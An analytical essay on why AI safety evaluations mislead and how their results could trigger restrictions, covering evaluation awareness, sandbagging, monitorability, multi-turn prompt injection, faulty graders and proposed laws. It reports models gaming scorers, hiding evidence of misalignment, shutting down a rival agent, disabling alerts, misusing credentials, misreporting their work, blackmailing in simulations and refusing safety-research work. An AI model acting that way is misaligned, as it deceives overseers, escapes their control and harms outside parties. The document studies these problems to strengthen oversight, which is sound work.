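In a propensity evaluation, a bigger worry than poor elicitation is that the model may behave differently because it knows it is being tested. Models notice contradictory tool responses, invented data and obstacles that look planted. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

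In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found substantial awareness in 43% of its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and counted a transcript only if the awareness seemed connected to a concrete choice the model made. The 20.6% and 43% figures can't be compared directly because the companies measured awareness differently.

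Anthropic's figure also doesn't show the direction of those choices. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, which makes it hard to know how much to discount the other results. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises 43% of the tests, the measured rate is 3.3%. A successor with the same tendencies that recognises 90% would have a measured rate of 1.4%, so it would look more than twice as safe although it behaved the same in real use.

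Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly meaning that they reason about what a test is meant to measure, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model that thinks a test is about solving a problem may treat a warning as part of the puzzle. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even if the exact rates were wrong.

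A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. AISI found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but that both could distinguish tests from real deployment when asked. Counting only these mentions would therefore underestimate models' awareness of being tested.

More realistic tests are the main remedy so far. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them, while another model simulates the responses from software tools. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic builds scenarios from real internal transcripts. Testers can also compare a model's behaviour in two versions of a scenario that differ only in the clues that it is a test. But if the model recognises both versions as tests, its behaviour will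 not differ between them, and the testers may wrongly conclude that awareness of being tested has no effect.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers this possibility, according to Business Standard. A model might sandbag to improve its chances of deployment, to reduce monitoring, or because a person told it to. The low score would look much like the result of poor elicitation, but better prompts and a bigger budget may not raise it if the model isn't trying.

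Testers should suspect that a model is hiding abilities if it fails easy tasks but passes harder ones that need the same skill, scores far below what its other results suggest, or improves abruptly after a little extra training. All of these patterns can have innocent explanations, since models are often uneven. Training the model on similar tasks is probably the best check available, because it rewards success and tends to bring out abilities the model already has.

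Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists among its limitations that they might have stronger ones than the company believes. AISI looked for a related problem by testing whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but the Opus 4.5 preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part, citing concerns such as involvement in their own training. Testers can count open refusals, but a half-hearted attempt at the same work would be much harder to distinguish from a lack of skill.

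### Falling monitorability

Testers often use a model's chain of thought to tell a mistake from a deliberate act. They can't do this if the model leaves out the relevant reasoning, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

A model can look safer than it is if a monitor misses some of its misbehavior. Suppose one model misbehaves in 4% of its tasks and the monitor catches 90% of those cases, so the company sees a rate of 3.6%. If the next model misbehaves just as often but the monitor catches only 45% of cases, the company sees 1.8% and may think its alignment training has worked.

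Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring picked up the relevant incidents. METR took some comfort from this, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says that ordinary pre-deployment testing can't determine whether models are misbehaving less or hiding it better, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

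The monitor therefore needs to be tested separately from the model. Business Standard reports that in October OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. Recorded incidents are useful, but they probably make the monitor look better than it is, since somebody has already caught them. Tasks where testers can independently check for cheating provide better evidence.

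### Long conversations and long jobs

Many safety tests send a model one message and grade one reply. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic criticised this practice in *Building strong safety evaluations*, a paper on how to design, run and report such tests. The paper points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests somebody built. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company warns that a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative looking for a partner. Each question may seem harmless, but the whole conversation suggests that the user intends to target vulnerable people.

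Cisco, which sells security products, compared the two kinds of test on 15 models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports these success rates for attackers.

| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
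| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer than Claude Opus 4.6 in the first column but clearly less safe in the second. Amazon's Nova Micro looks the worst of the five models in the first column but only third worst in the second. A buyer who saw only the single-message results could easily pick the wrong model.

Part of the increase may come from having more attempts. The conversations averaged 4.8 messages. If each message independently had the same chance of success as in the single-message test, attackers would succeed in about 16% of conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and 12% with GPT-5.4. That would account for all of the Claude figure but only half of the GPT-5.4 figure. This estimate is rough because the messages in a conversation build on each other and the two tests used different prompts.

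Five messages are also very few compared with the work of an agent that runs for days. An agent can misread an instruction early on and act on the mistake for hours. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Agents can also affect each other in ways that a test of a single agent can't reveal. @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes an Anthropic test in which Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

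To test conversations, Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, which fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. For longer work, the best evidence probably comes from monitoring real use inside the company, though a rare failure may take a long time to appear. OpenAI notes that its researchers may not use a model the way other people do.

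### Faulty questions and faulty graders

Some test questions are faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Those 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of the whole set was faulty. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Flawed checks lower scores while exposure in training raises them, and the two effects may not cancel out.

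A faulty answer key in a test of dangerous capabilities could make a capable model look harmless. When Epoch AI examined the companies' model cards, automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI values these tests because outsiders can compare the results across companies and over time. But an error in the answer key affects every model, so comparing results won't reveal it.

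A question can also be correct and still measure the wrong thing. A model that refused every question about suicide would do very well on a test that counted refusals, but it would fail someone in a crisis who needed support. Ryan reports that results can also change with small design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) already described many existing tests as limited indicators of capability or safety.

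AI graders add errors of their own. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that these include missing harmful information, favouring longer answers and preferring models from the grader's own company. A grader may also pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. On a benchmark in which models judge proposals for AI safety research, the model Anthropic tested agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

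Experts can find faulty test questions with the least effort by rechecking the ones that every strong model fails. New questions reduce the risk that models have already seen the answers. For AI graders, Anthropic suggests splitting a broad judgement into several parts, each marked pass or fail. People should then grade a sample of the same answers so that the developer knows how often the grader is wrong.

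### Tests that harm outsiders

Testing can also cause the kind of damage it is supposed to prevent, as it did in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

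Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, because the first search had missed some transcripts. It then scanned a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Meta and Google have also had breaches during misconfigured evaluations.

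People have disagreed about what the Anthropic incidents show about the models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked back this claim. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but it doesn't settle whether they should have noticed and stopped.

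Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and tested two newer models in it. It reports that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at concerning rates. Both did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a simulation can still do real damage, because that belief can be wrong. In the original incidents, the models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation.

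Anthropic has responded much as AISI did after its own testing incidents. According to Ryan, the company has temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, and it monitors web-search tests in real time. One drawback is that a model cut off from the internet may more easily detect that it is being tested. That drawback is worth accepting for hacking tests with the safeguards off, because a mistake can hurt someone who never agreed to take part.

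### "No danger found" and "shown to be safe"

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biologist who works on AI policy, recalls that her university journal club asked of every paper what the researchers had measured and which claims that supported. The same questions are useful for reading these results. If a model did not attack anything in 200 simulated tasks, the claim that it is safe to release still needs further argument, because that claim covers many other situations.

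How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on whether the test would have caught a fault. Redwood Research makes this point about alignment assessments, which should change people's minds only if they have high recall, meaning that they detect most of the models that really are misaligned. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a model has a serious fault, and r the test's recall. If sound models always pass, the chance that a model with a clean result is faulty is:

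p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being faulty before testing. A clean result from a test with 90% recall, meaning it detects 90% of faulty models, lowers that chance to about 1%. With 30% recall, the chance only falls to about 7%. Recall is hard to measure because testers need models they know are faulty. Researchers can deliberately train faults into a model and see whether a test finds them, but faults that arise by accident may be harder to detect.

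Adding more tests helps less if they tend to miss the same faulty models. Three tests that each miss 30% of faulty models will together miss only 2.7% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they all miss the same models, perhaps because those models recognise every test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about using AI agents for alignment research, where individually correct results could still add up to an overconfident safety assessment.

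A reviewer can also agree that a risk is low without agreeing that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for a review of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. If a rule requires precautions once a model reaches a threshold, a finding that risk is probably low doesn't settle whether those precautions are required.

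### Why imperfect tests are still worth running

Developers still have good reason to run these tests. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its internal tests found problems. In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", and @IT reports that it did so because of behaviour seen in evaluations. At OpenAI, AI agents that search for misbehaviour have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

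These successes are good evidence because an incomplete test can still find a real danger. If testers can reproduce a harmful action under realistic conditions, the developer has a problem, even if the test missed others. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, so current methods justify adding precautions better than they justify removing them.

Tests also improve with use. OpenAI turns problems found by its auditing agents into fixed tests that it can repeat on later models. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* explains that AISI has improved and expanded its sabotage tests since sharing early results in November 2025. But UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for signs of misalignment as "still nascent".

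Improvement on a known test is hard to interpret. Anthropic found that frontier models, including its own, would resort to blackmail in some simulated scenarios. It has since reported substantial progress on those scenarios, but broader searches of other simulated settings still turn up concerning behaviour. Training against a scenario may improve a model's behaviour in general, or only in that scenario. Testers can tell which has happened only by using scenarios that the training team has never seen, and they must replace those scenarios once the developer starts training on the results.

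## Turning an evaluation result into a restriction

A bad test result changes nothing unless someone is required to act on it. A trigger is a rule, written before the test, that imposes a specific restriction if the test gives a specific result. Agreeing on the rule is easier before the test, when nobody knows which model it will restrict, than afterwards, when the launch date of a finished product depends on it.

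### The parts of a trigger

A trigger starts from a capability threshold, which describes a dangerous ability by its possible real-world effects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. For biological and chemical risks, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

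The baseline for High is the tools people had in 2021. If testers instead compared each model with the previous year's, five small improvements could each look harmless but add up to a large one without ever setting off the trigger.

Nobody can test a threshold like this directly, so developers need a proxy test and a score at which to act. That score should include a safety margin. Suppose a model is too dangerous if it can break into a well-defended company network in one attempt out of ten, and testers give it 30 attempts in a simulation. If the rule restricts models that succeed at least three times, also one in ten, a model exactly at the danger level will go unrestricted 41% of the time by chance. If the rule restricts models after a single success, that figure falls to 4%, but a much weaker model, with a true success rate of 1%, will be restricted 26% of the time.

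A margin also accounts for abilities the test did not bring out. For models that may underperform on purpose, OpenAI's framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes this or a conservative upper estimate of the model's abilities.

Someone then has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which senior management can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A good rule would also cover the case where nobody decides. The safest default is for the restriction to begin when the result arrives and last until a named person signs a decision to lift it.

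A result near the cut-off calls for more testing. Any restriction should fit the way the harm would happen. If the main worry is theft, the developer needs stronger security. If it is misuse by customers, limiting access or withholding the release may be enough. If the model itself might cause harm, the restriction also has to cover use inside the company, and perhaps further training. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI's framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For Critical capability in any area, it calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

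Vague wording can undo a restriction. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping the misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it needed them only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. The framework uses "in conjunction with" in its description of the risk. The list of required safeguards next to that description has no such condition, although another passage links a safeguards report to long-range autonomy. Both readings are possible, and OpenAI was interpreting a rule that it had to follow itself.

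### Where a cautious threshold belongs

Any cut-off will restrict some safe models and clear some dangerous ones. The example below shows how the two errors trade off. Its inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous or how many of those a test would catch.

Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and clears 90% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 80 of them and clears 20. Of the 900 safe models, it flags 90 and clears 810. So 20 of the 830 cleared models (2.4%) are dangerous, compared with 80 of the 170 flagged models (47%).

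More than half of the flagged models are safe, even though the test is fairly accurate, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. If detection falls to 40%, perhaps because models recognise the test, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises to 6.9%. In the table's third case, testers lower the cut-off so that the test flags 95% of dangerous models but clears only 70% of safe ones.

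| Test, per 1,000 models | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models flagged | Chance a cleared model is dangerous | Chance a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of dangerous, clears 90% of safe | 20 | 90 | 2.4% | 47% |
| Flags 40% of dangerous, clears 90% of safe | 60 | 90 | 6.9% | 31% |
| Flags 95% of dangerous, clears 70% of safe | 5 | 270 | 0.8% | 26% |

The cautious test catches 15 more dangerous models than the first but also flags 180 more safe ones, or 12 for each extra dangerous model it catches. It is the better choice if releasing a dangerous model does more than 12 times as much damage as restricting a safe one.

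How cautious the threshold should be depends on the restriction. Two more weeks of testing for a safe model might lose its developer some sales, while OpenAI's framework covers harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Those harms could easily be more than 12 times as large as the lost sales. Refusing to release a safe model does much more harm than delaying it, because the public also loses the model's benefits. A developer or regulator should therefore use a cautious threshold for early, less disruptive steps, such as further tests and tighter security, and should usually want stronger evidence before taking more disruptive ones. Publishing a model's weights is an exception, and the cautious threshold should apply to that release itself.

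The same figures show when a test is too weak to justify release. The first test clears about 40 safe models for every dangerous one. If releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as restricting a safe one, it makes sense to release the models that pass. If the test detected only 40% of dangerous models, it would clear just 13 or 14 safe models for every dangerous one, and under the same 20-to-1 weighting it would be better to restrict even the models that pass.

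### Appeals and lifting a restriction

A developer can dispute a restriction by appealing against the finding, for example because the simulation was faulty or the grader misread the answers. It can also accept the finding and ask for the restriction to end because it has added safeguards. These two requests need different evidence, and a trigger should list the evidence that would be enough for each.

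The obvious way to appeal is to ask for another test, but passing a retest is weaker evidence of safety than passing the first time. Suppose the 170 flagged models in the first example take a second test that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. It would clear 81 of the 90 safe models and 16 of the 80 dangerous ones. About 16% of the cleared models would be dangerous, nearly seven times the rate among models that passed at the first attempt. If the two tests tend to make the same mistakes, the second adds even less information. A developer should therefore have to explain what was wrong with the first result, and a reviewer shouldn't let the developer keep retesting a model until it passes.

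The restriction should normally stay in place during the appeal, at least where release would be hard to reverse. But the reviewer needs a deadline, or a slow appeal could become a ban that nobody decided to impose. Thirty days might be reasonable for a cyber test that takes hours to run, though a laboratory trial would need much longer.

### What the companies' own policies require

OpenAI's framework applies its High and Critical levels to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model under the framework if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously promised not to release anything above "medium" risk.

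Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. The September 2025 version of its framework covers areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google also sets an alert threshold some way below each level, which gives the company time to prepare. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for a cyber level but had not reached the level. When a model does reach a critical level, Google calls for stronger security, and a company governance body must accept a safety case before general release.

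Anthropic used to have the firmest commitment to stop. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that unconditional pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasons that if one careful company stops while others continue, the less careful ones end up ahead. That is a fair point about a single company, but it leaves the pledge weakest in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

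OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies depend partly on what rivals do. If one company releases a dangerous model, the other can cite its own policy as a reason to do the same, so the least cautious developer could set the standard for the rest.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the fullest public example of a company applying its own trigger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after several days of tests. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the steps it had already taken. The company had begun to restrict network and tool access further and strengthen protection of the model's weights, and had paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. Monitors were also reading the model's chain of thought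 whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

OpenAI was right to take these steps on a suspicion, before further testing, because they cost relatively little and the company could have reversed them if the tests had cleared the model.

OpenAI then gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full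 control.

The expert tests were probably the strongest evidence, because the threshold refers to real, well-protected systems. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical and that the company's safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, initially limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

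Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

The weakest part was the rule for going ahead. The 2025 framework had left the safeguards for Critical models to be specified later, a gap that a critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. On 18 August, while Astra was still being examined, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). So the company was working out what a Critical model needed while preparing to release one. Its decision may have been correct, but outsiders could not compare it with a standard set beforehand.

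It is also unclear whether the promised halt to development ever took effect. The two-week pause in August covered only some of Astra's training. Whether that was enough depends on whether the halt was due once OpenAI could not rule out that the threshold had been reached, or only once it was sure. A trigger should specify this in advance, and the arithmetic above supports acting on "cannot rule out" for all but the most burdensome restrictions.

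A release decision should also name the kind of new evidence that would reopen it. To test whether Astra would exceed its instructions, OpenAI adapted the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. Four weeks after OpenAI's release decision, AISI published the test in which Astra sometimes attacked software outside its permitted scope. The two tests used different settings, so AISI's result doesn't show that the release was wrong, but it is a good example of the kind of evidence to name.

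### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

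OpenAI's High and Critical levels concern a model's capabilities rather than the tendencies described in these findings. As far as the public can tell, no published threshold required OpenAI to cancel the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, explaining that the model would not have served users well.

The decision was still encouraging, because OpenAI found a fault in a nearly finished product, said so publicly and did not sell it. OpenAI gave up fairly little, though, since GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. The decision would have been stronger evidence of restraint if the model had put OpenAI far ahead of its rivals, or if customers would have liked it despite the danger.

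Nobody outside OpenAI knows what score would have been good enough, so outsiders can't check whether it will hold a later model to the same standard. A simple rule would block any model that does worse than its predecessor on deception or staying within scope, by more than chance would explain. This rule would have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra. But comparison alone would let a bad model through if the previous one was just as bad, so the rule would also need a fixed limit. The tests would also need to include scenarios that the developer had not trained on.

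### Triggers with the force of law

Companies made all the decisions described so far. The EU can already order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the US government has no comparable power. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He compared this to aircraft inspection.

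The framework Anthropic published with his essay would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research. According to Quartz (2026), it named four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

In October, Politico obtained details of a draft bill that Anthropic had presented to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model's release if it determined that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. This list omits the fourth risk in the June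 framework, AI that speeds up AI development.

The figures are close to those in California's SB 53, which define the risks that companies must plan for, and far lower than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's framework. But the word "imminently" could make the power hard to use. An evaluation can show that a model is able to help with an attack, but rarely that someone is about to carry one out. If a developer publishes the weights of a model with strong biological skills, an attack might come a year later, or never. A court could reasonably doubt that this is imminent, even though the release would be the last chance to prevent it. The reported wording also gives no probability, so the government might not be able to act on a 5% chance of 2,000 deaths, even though that means 100 expected deaths.

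According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objects that the draft would let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe is imminent, while overriding some state laws. Anthropic's spokesperson described the draft as a version of the June framework that would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes considerably further. Its second principle would let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The fourth would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Under the fifth, on pacing, the government would stop a model's training or release if the model passed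 a set level of capability and its protections had not improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. Restricting a model would require proof only that its protections were inadequate for the level it had reached, not that a disaster was near. The first is much closer to something an evaluation can establish, and the developer would know how to get the restriction lifted. But the essay leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency. Bullock agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support a bill that contains them, because the only federal bill it has backed so far left them out.

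### The missing measurements

Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, argues that thresholds can't be enforced until someone can measure them. He notes that Amodei concedes the capability measures needed for pacing are still in development, Business Standard reports. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue more broadly that judging models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become.

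In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) observes that research on AI risk could take decades to mature. He suggests that companies treat early safety commitments as the first version of a product, which they test and improve. Critics should then look less at whether a commitment is rigorous and more at how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open problems it has listed.

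Karnofsky mainly describes company policies. Congress can't revise a statute every few months, and a developer facing prosecution is entitled to a clear rule. A law could address this by specifying the kinds of harm and the process, and letting an agency update the tests and cut-offs.

Desai's objection is also too strong for some dangers. OpenAI could tell that Astra had crossed a threshold because the model broke into real, hardened software, and a regulator could have used the same evidence. The objection is much more convincing for loss of control or self-improvement. A weak test for these dangers can still find some dangerous models, but the example with 40% detection shows that a pass would mean little. If a law relied on such tests, it should also require the developer to show by other means that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise the regulator would allow the release of every model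 it couldn't prove dangerous.

### Mistakes and capture

A regulator could also use blocking powers badly. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, considers a licensing system like the one for medicines. He doubts that one body could understand all the risks of such a general technology, and he expects both the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on the regulator. He also thinks licensing would concentrate too much power.

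Even a competent regulator will make mistakes. In the first example, it would restrict 90 safe models to catch 80 dangerous ones. The developers of those 90 would complain, often with good reason, while the public would rarely learn about the disasters that the other restrictions prevented. A regulator in that position will probably become more lenient over time unless the law protects it.

A captured regulator, one that has come to serve the companies it oversees, could still look respectable from the outside. Westover and Sheffield warn that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Desai suspects that American companies want rules they can define themselves, as protection against cheaper Chinese models. thezvi worries that developers could game the required risk reports. He thinks Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another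 as its real policy.

The best reply is that AI companies already hold this power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A company that decides on its own model has a more direct interest in the outcome than any regulator. Amodei at least partly agrees, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

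That reply doesn't remove the dangers, but it changes the comparison. The law could reduce these dangers by having one body run the tests and another decide whether to restrict or clear a model, and by requiring published reasons for every decision. Allowing appeals to a court would help against political pressure. Ball's worry about scope is a good argument for starting with a short list of harms, such as the three in Anthropic's draft, but a weaker argument against any blocking power.

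### The case for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think triggers of this kind are inadequate. They announced their own bill on 3 September 2026 and, according to Common Dreams, introduced it the same month. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, that can easily be modified to do so, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

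Other advanced development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

Supporters of a ban doubt that regulators can let development continue and still stop it in time. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that Amodei's waiting periods are too short and that nothing in his proposal would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI argued in response to Amodei's June essay that governments must restrict development worldwide, because restricting deployment would not prevent a catastrophe. Amadori's objection is a serious one to the October draft, which reportedly covers only releases, but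 it is weaker against the November principles, which would also let the government block training and internal use.

Amodei replies that a stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi finds this incomplete because Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible or how he would find out if he was wrong. thezvi also thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow more caution, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country.

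A ban also needs a trigger. Someone has to decide whether a system matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a developer could dispute every part of that definition. Some people would say that the best models of 2026 already qualify. Supporters of a ban could answer that the line can be set far below the dangerous level, so the measurement needn't be precise. But a lower line forbids more systems that are useful. Any cautious threshold involves this trade-off, though here crossing it triggers the most burdensome restriction.

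For systems below that line, the bill leads to something like what Amodei wants, a federal agency that monitors frontier models for dangerous capabilities and reviews them under fixed rules. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the time before those rules exist. Sanders and Casar would have developers wait until the agency is ready, while Amodei would let them continue at a slower pace.

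## Releasing a model under safeguards

Most restrictions short of a ban are meant to let the public use a model without gaining access to its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra this way after rating its cyber capability Critical. Whether such a release is reasonable depends on how well the safeguards withstand people trying to get past them, and on what the developer can do when someone succeeds.

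### What each layer can stop

Each layer of protection has weaknesses that another may cover.

| Layer | What it can stop | How it can fail | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Plain requests for harmful help | Odd wording, a cover story, a task split into innocent parts | Users can train it away |
| Input and output filters | Harmful requests and answers that the model would let through | Disguised text, or attacks that look like ordinary work | Users needn't run them |
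| Identity checks | Anonymous use, and new accounts after a ban | Stolen identities, or a vetted user with bad intentions | No effect |
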